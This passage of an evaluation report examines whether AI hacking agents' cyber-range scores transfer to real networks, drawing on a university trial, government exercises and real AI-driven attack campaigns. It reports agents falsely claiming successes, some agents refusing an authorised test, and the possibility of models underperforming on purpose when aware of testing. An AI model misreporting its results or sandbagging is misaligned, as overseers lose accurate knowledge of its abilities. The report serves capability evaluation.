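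The university's policy on reporting vulnerabilities gave the testers legal protection and banned destructive actions. A researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop it at any time, while one of the university's IT staff watched the network. No agent went outside the permitted scope.

The testers had to report as many vulnerabilities as they could, instead of reaching one objective. The researchers paid the professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. ARTEMIS, the scaffold that Gray Swan promotes, has a supervisor that assigns tasks to other agents and a module that checks their findings before submitting them. It ran once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models, in which Claude Sonnet 4 did the hands-on work. The researchers counted only the first ten of its 16 hours.

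The table includes scores on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, where the researchers give them.

| Tester | Valid reports | False reports | Total score | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 0 | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | 2 | 95.2 | – |
| Median professional | 6.5 | 0 | 59.0 | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 5 | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 3 | 38.6 | – |
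| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 3 | 23.6 | 35% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 19.4 | 45.9% |

Three other agents reported nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck early. ARTEMIS used the same models but didn't refuse.

The total score is

S = Σ (TCᵢ + Wᵢ),

where TCᵢ measures how technically difficult vulnerability i was to find and exploit, and Wᵢ is a weight from 1 to 8 for its severity. By this formula, the better ARTEMIS run beat nine of the ten professionals. By the number of valid reports it would have come third, behind two professionals with 13 each.

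The formula has no penalty for false reports, the agents' most obvious weakness. About 3% of the professionals' reports were false (2 of 71), compared with 34% of the agents' (14 of 41). In one case, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in to a system that had sent it back to the login page. On a range, a program that checks for a marker file would give no credit for this claim, but it also wouldn't measure how much time a company's staff would lose checking such reports.

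The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, and the mixed version cost $59. Lin and colleagues estimate that a professional tester costs $60 an hour. The ARTEMIS figures exclude the cost of the researcher who watched the agents. If that person also cost $60 an hour, even the cheaper version would cost about $78 an hour.

The agents and professionals also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a machine that testers had to operate through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS had trouble with the interface and reported only minor problems on that machine. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because modern browsers would not open it. A range with only command-line services would hide the agents' weakness with graphical interfaces and could make them look better than they are.

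### Where the university results disagree with benchmarks

Incalmo's failure at the university is the clearest conflict with a range result. In Singer and colleagues' tests, it captured at least one target in 37 of MHBench's 40 networks, but it found nothing at the university. Lin and colleagues blame its rigid task plan, which it couldn't adapt to the new environment. The failure shows that a system can do very well on many networks of 22 to 50 hosts and still find nothing on one with 8,000, though a single attempt with a different model doesn't show that the MHBench score was wrong.

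Cybench also failed to predict the live results. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS and CyAgent had nearly the same scores on Cybench's puzzles, and Lin and colleagues attributed the small difference to chance. On the university network, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent. A puzzle on one machine needs little long-term planning, so it can't show the benefit of a scaffold that helps with planning. CyAgent also did better with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench, but slightly worse at the university. One live run with each model is too few to establish that the order really changed.

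In both the live test and AgentCyberRange, agents had trouble recognising vulnerabilities that they could exploit. Lin and colleagues chose four vulnerabilities that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. It found all four at least once, so it could exploit them but hadn't recognised them without help. On AgentCyberRange, GPT-5.5's web score rose mainly when the researchers told it which pages were vulnerable.

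Some agents also stopped far too soon. Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their time. An agent that has to capture a flag has a clear endpoint, but one looking for an unknown number of flaws has to decide when to stop. A range with a single objective may therefore overstate how persistent an agent would be in an open-ended search.

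The university test provides almost no evidence about detection, because the IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. It also doesn't show whether an agent could take over a whole network, because no tester had to. The models were much older than the ones that solved Zero Energy. The results are better evidence of how benchmarks differ from live networks than of what agents can do now.

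### What AISI found on its own platform

AISI's two-week exercise on the staging copy of its research platform used less than £1,000 worth of tokens. One model found, for under £150, a five-step path that was new to AISI. The three methods AISI tried produced very different numbers of false alarms.

In the first method, a model read the platform's source code. This method was the easiest to set up and produced the most warnings labelled "high" or "critical". It also took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to check the warnings. Many of the reported flaws were less serious than labelled or impossible to exploit. Some were compromises AISI had made deliberately, and others had protections elsewhere in the code.

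In the second method, an agent explored the running system by itself. In the third, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. Both methods uncovered the misconfiguration behind the five-step path. They gave more conclusive results, probably because an agent that has to carry out an attack gets immediate evidence of whether a flaw is real.

There was no competing team of human testers. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They made that judgment in hindsight, so it's weaker evidence than the university's side-by-side comparison.

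The exercise confirms AISI's finding from range tests that models can combine several steps into one attack. It also extends that finding to a cloud system, which Zero Energy doesn't include, and to flaws that nobody had planted. AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the result can't confirm a success rate, though it doesn't contradict the range scores.

The detection results show how much a range's conclusions could depend on its security product. The basic product missed the agent, while the more advanced one noticed unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to use other identities' access. A range with only the basic product would therefore have made the agent look stealthier than a range with only the advanced one. The exercise didn't test whether a security team would have understood the alerts and stopped the attack in time. It also left out the break-in, like other tests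 that start with the attacker already inside the network.

### Public code from nine government organisations

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the UK's technology ministry, held weekly sessions in which staff used AI models to search the government's public source code. Its June 2026 case study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, covers nine organisations and a month of work. The teams had official access to the models and chose their own methods. They reported 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each.

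The cost per real vulnerability is higher if any of the 407 findings were false or harmless. The centre doesn't give a false alarm rate, and some findings concerned weaknesses that other protections already covered. It warns that agents produce possible findings much faster than people can check them. In one team, a person checked every line of the results. There was no comparison with experts working without AI.

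Some of the findings were serious, including one that would have let an outsider run code on a system that helped maintain an important digital service. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. These findings support the argument that real organisations have ways in that nobody has used yet. They also concern the outer boundary, which went untested in Zero Energy because of a router error.

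The centre also concluded that many of the best models, and some slightly behind them, are about equally good at scanning code if people organise the work well. Results differed much more in Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and the Astra models always succeeded. Scanning code is a series of short tasks that people can divide up and check, while Zero Energy required a model to sustain a long attack by itself, so small differences in reliability at each step added up.

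No agent attacked a running network in the centre's exercise, so it didn't test lateral movement or detection. The 407 findings therefore don't show that 407 intrusions were possible.

### Counting all the flaws in practice applications

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose a way of scoring agents that could be used on real systems, but they tried it on three deliberately vulnerable open-source applications, so they didn't need an organisation's permission to attack a live service. Five of the six researchers work for Ethiack, a security company.

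Experts first listed 108 vulnerabilities in the three applications. One application, taken from a set of capture-the-flag challenges, had 20 of these vulnerabilities. Scoring an agent only on whether it captured the flag would not show how many of the 20 it noticed.

A language model compares each of the agent's reports with the experts' list. A matching algorithm then gives credit for each vulnerability at most once, so an agent gains nothing by describing the same flaw five times. Two measures summarise the result:

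- Precision is the share of the agent's reports that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the known vulnerabilities that the agent found.

Conde and colleagues tested nine combinations of an agent program and a model, running each three times on every application. Every combination missed many vulnerabilities in a single run. When the researchers merged the findings from the three runs, the program Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled its recall and stayed fairly precise. Another program, PentAGI, with the same model, accumulated so many false reports that its F₀.₅ score on the merged findings was lower than its average for single runs.

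F₀.₅ combines precision P and recall R, giving more weight to precision:

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

An invented example shows how this score can fall even when an agent finds more vulnerabilities. Suppose an application has 60 known vulnerabilities, and in one run an agent finds 15 of them and makes 10 false reports. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 25%, and its score is 0.47. After three runs, it has found 24 vulnerabilities but made 36 false reports. Its recall has risen to 40%, but its precision has fallen to 40%, and its score is 0.40.

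These tests support the finding from the ranges that results depend on the scaffold as well as the model. They also limit what a company can infer from a perfect score like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy, because an agent can reach one objective every time and still miss most of a network's weaknesses. This matters little to an attacker, who needs only one attack path, but a lot to a company using the agent to find what it needs to fix.

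The list of known vulnerabilities is incomplete, so if an agent finds a real flaw that the experts missed, the scoring counts it as a false report until someone checks it. Conde and colleagues recommend that experts regularly review unmatched reports and update the list. Their study didn't include human testers or defenders, so it doesn't show how the agents compare with professionals or whether defenders would detect them.

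### GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that used Claude

Attacks by criminals and spies provide evidence from networks that researchers could not get permission to test. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

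If "a handful" means three to six, the success rate was 10% to 20%. But even an exact count wouldn't make this rate reliable. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it may have missed successes that involved other tools. It also banned the group's accounts as it found them, which may have ended some attacks that would have succeeded. And the group chose its own targets, so they don't represent organisations in general.

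Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when Claude could attack, when it could use stolen login details, and which data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The operator's decisions may have mattered more than one would expect from so few minutes, because someone who notices in two minutes that an agent is following a false lead can save it hours of useless work.

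The help matters especially because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work. ARTEMIS made similar false claims on the university network, so two very different sources show that false claims of success were a problem for agents in 2025. The campaign also confirms that agents could carry out much of an attack on a real organisation, but because the agent had help, it can't confirm a score from a range where the agent works alone.

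### A campaign with visible failures

In October 2026, the security researcher Snorre Fagerland observed a Chinese-speaking hacker using agents to attack online shops and other company websites, mainly in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites, broke into more than 100 and failed at the rest. The hacker's instructions were less than 100 Chinese characters long.

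This is a success rate of about 8%. Realtid's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* gives a typical rate of around 10% for the AI hacking tools that Fagerland's company, NorForge, has watched. With 1,200 attempts, chance alone would usually move an 8% rate by less than two percentage points. The bigger problem is that Fagerland could watch only hackers who had left their control panels open to the internet. More careful hackers may choose different targets and have a different success rate.

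Some of the reported break-ins may also be false. Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents, and Cummins was investigating a report about a supplier's website, but an agent's own log may be the only evidence for some of the others.

The 8% can't be compared directly with the Astra models' 100% on Zero Energy. The hacker spent an estimated $5,000 on tokens, or about $4 per site, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The hacker's agents also had an easier objective, since they only needed to break into a website. SharkNinja says its affected site contained only product support information. On Zero Energy, the Astra models had to get through a company's inner defences, though they didn't have to break in from the internet.

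It is also unclear how hard the agents tried before they failed. NDTV reports that successful intrusions typically took about 23 hours. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* says agents spent an average of 23 hours before either breaking in or moving on. If TechRadar is right, most failures followed a serious attempt. If not, the agents may have abandoned many sites within minutes. TechRadar also notes that the cost is only an estimate and that it's very difficult to tell which models the hacker used.

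### Google's claim of a fully automated attack

On 16 November 2026, Google announced what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran entirely without human involvement. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the system looked for vulnerabilities, wrote attacks and carried them out. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's investigators examined the attackers' tools, so the evidence is stronger than a rumour, but this is one company's finding rather than a government's confirmation.

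Google hasn't named a group or a state. It calls the attackers Russian-speaking because of comments in their code. That is weak evidence of who they were, since anyone can write comments in Russian or reuse someone else's code. If investigators don't know who ran an attack, they also don't know how skilled the attackers were or how much work they did outside the system.

Otto's account doesn't include the number of attempts or successes, but it gives a reason to expect many failures. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two vulnerabilities in October, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared within days, and most didn't work. Google thinks AI probably wrote most of them.

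Google is one of several companies to claim a "first." Anthropic had described GTG-1002 as the first large attack carried out mostly without human intervention. In August 2026, *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* in Tom's Hardware reported an Israeli company's rival claim about an attack on Taiwan's government. The claims may all be true under different definitions, because investigators have no agreed way to measure autonomy. For example, they might disagree about whether to count the person who chose the targets as part of the attack.

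### Why attack reports don't give success rates

The attacks that investigators see are not a random sample. Suppose that they see a share d₁ of successful attacks and a share d₀ of failed ones. If the true success rate is s, the rate among the attacks they see will be

s·d₁ / (s·d₁ + (1 − s)·d₀).

As an invented example, suppose a security company hears about 60% of successful attacks, because the victims ask for help, but only 10% of failed ones. If attackers succeed 5% of the time, the company will see a success rate of 24%. An AI developer might have the opposite bias if clumsy attackers are easier to catch. If it sees 60% of failed attacks and 20% of successful ones, a true success rate of 25% will look like 10%.

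Even the largest collections of cases are unrepresentative. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which leaves out everyone it didn't catch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's published cases "aren't typical" and that it chose the most notable ones. In those cases, people still selected the targets and reviewed the stolen data. None of the cyberattacks used Anthropic's strongest models, those in the Mythos and Fable classes, so they can't show whether range results for those models carry over to real networks.

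Sometimes investigators know how an attack agent works but not whether it succeeds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent whose instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Researchers captured the instructions with a decoy AI service that didn't run the attacker's tools, so the 100,000 limit isn't evidence of what the agent achieved.

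Evidence on stealth is mixed as well. Google says automated tools leave obvious traces, which fits the noisy behaviour in range experiments. But Anthropic's 2026 report describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI to keep its tools hidden from security products. Attackers with a strong reason to avoid detection may behave very differently from an agent that isn't scored on stealth. Investigators also learn most about attackers who leave traces, so their reports probably make AI attacks look noisier than they are.

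Accidental intrusions during evaluations are often better documented, but one company's response doesn't show how often others would detect or stop a similar attack. For example, Hugging Face said in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) that it had detected its July intruder largely with its own AI, which is useful evidence about only one defender.

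## Judging how far a result carries over

The most direct way to test whether a range result transfers is to run the same agents on a real network. Few evaluators can do this, so most have to reason from the differences between the range and the network they care about.

### Running the same agents in both places

In a paired measurement, every agent attempts the same objective on both networks, with the same scaffold, token budget, instructions and starting position. If testing on a live network is too risky, the second network can be a staging copy, like the one AISI made of its research platform. It's best to alternate runs between the two networks, because the model's provider may change something partway through the test.

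Suppose an agent succeeds in 15 of 20 runs on the range and 6 of 20 on the staging copy. Its success rate is 45 percentage points lower on the staging copy, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 73 points. The evaluator can be confident that the range was easier, but can't tell precisely how much easier. The interval also applies only to these two networks.

It's also hard to apply the result to another agent. Suppose a newer agent succeeds on the range 95% of the time. If the staging copy cuts every agent's success rate by the same proportion, as from 75% to 30% for the first agent, the newer agent would succeed there 38% of the time. But the copy might instead cut every agent's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. The first agent's odds fell sevenfold, from 3 to 0.43, and the same cut would give the newer agent a success rate of 73%.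 The first agent's results fit both rules equally well, so the evaluator needs paired results from several agents, including weak and strong ones, to choose between them.

### Why rankings can transfer when success rates don't

The rule about odds also explains how a range can rank agents correctly while getting their success rates wrong. If pᵢⱼ is the chance that agent i succeeds on network j, the rule is

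log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ − dⱼ,

where aᵢ is the agent's ability and dⱼ is the network's difficulty. A harder network lowers every agent's success rate, but it can't change their order, because dⱼ is the same for all of them. In this invented example, the odds on the real network are six times lower than on the range:

| Agent | Range | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 28% |
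| C | 40% | 10% |

The ranking of agents can change if something about the real network hurts one agent more than another. If agent A makes thousands of login attempts and agent B is quiet, a security team might stop A almost every time and rarely notice B. Incalmo may be another example. It did very well on MHBench but failed on the university network, where its rigid task plan mattered more. To judge whether a ranking is likely to transfer, an evaluator should therefore look for differences between the networks that affect the agents unequally.

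Irregular's tests of two OpenAI models come close to a paired measurement. Its CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, including planning and recovering from mistakes. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 59%. On FrontierCyber, which uses real products, they solved 15% and 38% of the challenges. Astra did better on both benchmarks, and both models' odds of success were lower on FrontierCyber by similar factors, about 2.1 for Sol and 2.3 for Astra. But the two benchmarks set different tasks, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of realism alone.

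Two agents are also too few to show that a ranking transfers. Two unrelated tests would rank two agents in the same order half the time, but would rank five in the same order only once in 120 times. Even with five agents, matching rankings are weak evidence if the agents differ widely in age, because the newest will probably win on any test. It's more informative to compare agents that have similar scores on the range but work in different ways.

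### Agents trained by trial and error

Most research on transfer concerns agents that learn by trial and error in a simulator. These agents learn how to respond to particular inputs, but another simulator may present the same situation as different inputs. Saika and colleagues had to overcome this problem when they moved policies out of CyberWheel in October 2026.

The researchers put a translator on each side of the policy. One function, φ, converts what the policy observes in the new simulator, s_B, into the form it learned in CyberWheel. The policy π_A then chooses an action, and a second function, ψ, converts that into an action the new simulator accepts:

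a_B = ψ(π_A(φ(s_B))).

Both translators use the stages of an attack as a common set of terms. The policy chooses a machine, and fixed rules determine the next step against it, such as listing its services or exploiting one of them, so the policy determines only part of the attack. In the two discovery stages, its choice of machine has no effect.

The fixed rules may still leave data from the two simulators looking different, for example because one network is larger. Saika and colleagues therefore added a learned component, trained to make the data so similar that a second program could not tell which simulator it came from. The training used only observations from random actions in each simulator, so it required no successful attacks in the new one.

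| Method | CyberWheel | NetSecGame | CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 0.2% | 0% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% | – |
| Fixed rules | 99.1% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Fixed rules and learned alignment | 60.5% | 45.2% | 100% |

In CyberBattleSim, the version with only fixed rules took over none of the eight machines needed to win, while random actions took over an average of 2.6. The same position in the version's input meant different things in the two simulators, so it did almost nothing.

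Saika and colleagues emphasise that the success rate fell by 15.3 points between CyberWheel and NetSecGame with learned alignment, compared with 51.7 points without it. The drop was smaller only because the aligned version won much less often in CyberWheel; it didn't win more often in NetSecGame. An evaluator who wants an agent that works on a real network should compare success rates there, since an agent that rarely wins in either place can also have a small drop.

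The 100% result in CyberBattleSim also calls for caution, because the policy had up to 500 steps per episode, compared with 25 in NetSecGame. The paper's abstract says that transfer fully preserved performance in "closely aligned environments", but the only perfect result came from CyberBattleSim, which the paper elsewhere treats as the simulator least like CyberWheel.

The evidence about real software is much weaker. Saika and colleagues used NASim, a simulator that can also run its networks on containers and virtual machines. They compared how often different policies used each of five types of action, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The translated policies had divergences of 0.087 and 0.085 from a policy evaluated directly on the emulated network, and the untranslated CyberWheel policy had 0.111. Translation therefore made the mix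 of actions slightly more similar, but this doesn't show that the attacks worked. An agent that took the right actions in reverse order would have a divergence of zero and might compromise nothing. Saika and colleagues leave full tests on emulated networks to future work, and expect problems that simulators leave out, such as attacks that don't match the installed software version and services that respond differently each time.

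CyberWheel itself could make those tests easier. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US built it to train defensive agents, and *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (2024) describes how it combines simulation with emulation. The designer defines the network once, and agents train on it in the fast simulation. They then face a virtualised network with the same configuration, where they see alerts that detection tools produce from real logs. If an agent does well in the simulation but badly on the virtualised network, a difference in network design can't be the reason.

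*Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) describes CyGIL, a system older than CyberWheel that also trains and tests agents across both kinds of network. Sharing such systems saves a lot of work. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) estimates that building an environment from scratch may take a year or more, and even then an agent trained there may not work on a real network.

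The first published CyberWheel results, for an agent that learned to place decoys, came from simulation alone. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that CyberWheel's results still depend on particular scenarios and assumptions about detection tools. Simulated networks can also be tiny. The one in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) had five hosts. Emulating it would show how much harder real software makes the task, but not how the agent would perform on a network of 5,000 hosts.

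### ARENA's test of defensive agents

*ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) measures transfer for agents that defend networks by reading logs. Its method separates the attack, the environment, what the environment lets the agent observe, the agent and the rules it must follow. Evaluators keep the attack and the rules fixed while changing the environment, so they can find the cause of any change in the result.

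The experiment in June 2026 mixed a five-stage ransomware attack with six harmless events, three of which resembled parts of the attack. Barbieri and colleagues wrote the same 11 events in three log formats. The Elastic and Splunk formats keep all the facts about an event together. The osquery format puts a program and its network connection in separate rows that share an ID number.

Two simple rule-based agents then read the logs, but only one could join the rows. Both detected all five stages of the attack in every format. With the osquery logs, the agent that couldn't join rows identified the responsible program in only three of the five stages. In the other two, a defender relying on this agent would have known that an attack was happening but not which program to stop. An evaluator who counted only detections would have rated the two agents equal.

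Barbieri and colleagues built one agent with this defect and one without it, so the experiment shows that their method can find a known defect but doesn't measure how common such defects are. They also changed only the log format, a small part of the difference between two real networks.

Claude Opus 4.8 went through the same test once. It detected all five stages in the Elastic and Splunk formats but only one in osquery, where it also exceeded the limit on how much it could read. One run isn't enough to tell whether the low osquery result was typical or whether the limit caused it.

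### What carries over to language models

The 0% result in CyberBattleSim is a poor guide to how a language model like GPT-6 Astra would perform on a new network. A language model doesn't learn its actions from the range, and it can read an error message it has never seen, so it is unlikely to stop working because two numbers in its input have changed places.

But scaffold builders can fit their scaffolds too closely to a range. If they revise the instructions after every failure on one network, the final version may depend on that network's layout, even though nobody has retrained the model. They should keep at least one network aside until the scaffold is finished. The Opus 4.8 run is also weak evidence that changing how information is presented can affect language models.

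ARENA's main lesson for attack agents is to change one thing at a time. Barbieri and colleagues warn against changing several parts of a test at once without recording it. If an evaluator moves an agent from a small undefended range to a large defended one and its success rate halves, the evaluator can't tell whether the size or the defenses caused the drop.

### Reasoning from the differences

Without a paired measurement, evaluators can start by writing down exactly what they want to claim, including the agent, the target and the objective. "GPT-6.2 Astra can hack companies" is too vague to check. A more specific claim would be that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, could break in from the internet and take over the network of a company with 2,000 machines, a cloud login service and a security team.

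The next step is to list how the range differs from this company and estimate how each difference affects the score. The estimates below are illustrative.

| Zero Energy's difference from the company | Effect on the agent's score | Likely size | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds to alerts | Raises it | Large | Add a scripted response, then a live defender |
| The agent starts with internal access | Raises it | Large | Correct the router and start outside |
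| Far fewer machines | Raises it | Moderate | Add realistic decoys |
| No careless users or forgotten accounts | Lowers it | Moderate to large | Add open sessions and old accounts |
| No internet access for research | Lowers it | Small to moderate | Add copies of manuals and tools |
| No cloud login service | Unclear | Possibly large | Use a staging copy of the company's system |

The evaluator should write these sizes as ranges, such as "lowers the success rate by 20 to 70 points", before further runs. It helps if several people do this separately, because large disagreements show where a test would be most useful. The ranges should be wide, since even AISI badly misjudged how long Zero Energy would go unsolved.

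A difference is worth testing if it could plausibly change the claim. Testing each difference separately takes the fewest runs, but the effect of one can depend on whether another is present. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on the original range, 95% with forgotten accounts added and 20% with a defender added. Adding the two effects predicts 25% for a range with both. The true figure might be 60% if the forgotten accounts let the agent finish before the defender reacts. An evaluator who suspects such an interaction should also test the two together.

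Finally, the evaluator narrows the claim to what the tests support. If nobody has tested cloud logins, the claim shouldn't cover companies that rely on them. AISI's result might support this claim: "Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small Windows network from the inside, without login credentials, when nobody responds." That's much less than the invented company wanted to know, but it could still be useful to a company with a similar network that nobody watches at weekends.

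### A worked example of an attack from outside

Sometimes the evaluator has to estimate a whole attack when the range measured only part of it. Zero Energy, for example, ended up measuring only what the models could do from the inside. The chance of a successful attack from outside is

P(success) = P(gets in) × P(reaches the objective, once inside) × P(isn't stopped).

This example is illustrative. Suppose that the agent has a 30% chance of getting in. Once inside, its chance of reaching the objective is 74–100%, the interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs. Its chance of not being stopped is anywhere from 20% to 80%. The results are

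- at the low end, 0.30 × 0.74 × 0.20 = 4%
- at the high end, 0.30 × 1.00 × 0.80 = 24%.

Nearly all of the width of the 4–24% estimate comes from uncertainty about the defenders, whom the test range didn't include. Fixing the agent's chance of not being stopped at 50% would narrow the estimate to 11–15%, while fixing its chance of reaching the objective at 87% would narrow it only to 5–21%. Even 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs would narrow it only to 6–24%. Learning that the agent avoids being stopped 40–60% of the time would narrow it to 9–18%, with no more runs on the undefended range.

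The 20–80% range is a guess, but defences do vary widely. Geller (2026), in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*, reports on two practice attacks by the US cybersecurity agency that ended very differently. The 30% chance of getting in is also a guess, and treating it as exact makes the answer look more precise than it is. If it could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the result would be 1–40%.

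The factors may not be independent either. Companies with weak outer defences often have weak inner ones. Suppose that half of the target companies are strong and half are weak:

| Company | Gets in | Reaches the objective | Isn't stopped | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 80% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Weak | 50% | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Average | 30% | 90% | 50% | 20.8% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 13.5%, but the true average for the whole attack is 20.8%. Most of the companies the agent gets into are weak, so its chances there are better than average. Multiplying the averages can also give too high a figure. If breaking in sets off an alarm, the defenders will be more alert than usual by the time the agent is inside, and a difficult internal network gives them more time to act. Calculating each average only from attacks that got through the previous stage avoids both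 errors.

One company might accept a 4% risk of a successful attack, but a criminal who attacked 100 similar companies would expect about four successes.

### Claims that a model lacks a capability

To argue from a model's failures that it can't carry out a dangerous attack, a developer has to rule out every other reason for those failures.

The developer first needs to show that success was possible. The range should have a proven attack path, working tools and defences no stronger than those of the weakest targets the claim covers. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy wouldn't meet this standard. The model solved 34 of FrontierCyber's challenges on real products, so it would have been wrong to infer from that failure that Sol couldn't attack real systems.

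To have a fair chance, the model also needs its safeguards off, the best available scaffold and a large token budget. Even then, a model that can't complete an attack alone might still help a skilled criminal with the hardest step. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security.

Hints can show how far a model is from succeeding. The evaluator might first give it only the objective, then add a map of the network, then a list of the weaknesses, and finally an expert's complete plan. If the model fails even with the plan, small improvements to the scaffold probably won't be enough. If it needs only the map to succeed, a better search tool might let it succeed without hints.

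An agent that fails many runs in a row may still have a low rate of success. After 50 failures in 50 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 straight failures. Those runs would cost about $500,000 at $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Even at a rate of 0.1%, attackers who made 100,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times.

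The model may also have failed on purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show about its behaviour elsewhere. Those results concern whether the model respects boundaries, but the same doubt applies to tests of how well it can attack. An evaluator can look for steps that a model repeatedly fails on the range but completes easily in ordinary programming tasks, which may mean it is holding back. A model that held back consistently would be much harder to catch.

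A claim that a model cannot carry out an attack also goes out of date, because users can build better tools for the model after its release. Newer models may also succeed soon. The Straits Times reports that AISI sees no evidence that progress in cyber capabilities will slow. A developer should therefore give the claim an expiry date, perhaps three months away, and repeat the tests earlier if someone releases a much better scaffold.

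Barnett and Thiergart object that no test can set an upper limit on capability. This is correct if the limit has to be certain, but developers and governments have to decide with less than certainty. They can reasonably rely on a model's failures if it does badly on several soft ranges even when given an expert's plan. This argument is much harder to make for a model that completes most of an attack and then stops. Its developer would need other evidence, such as tests of the safeguards that are supposed to prevent misuse.
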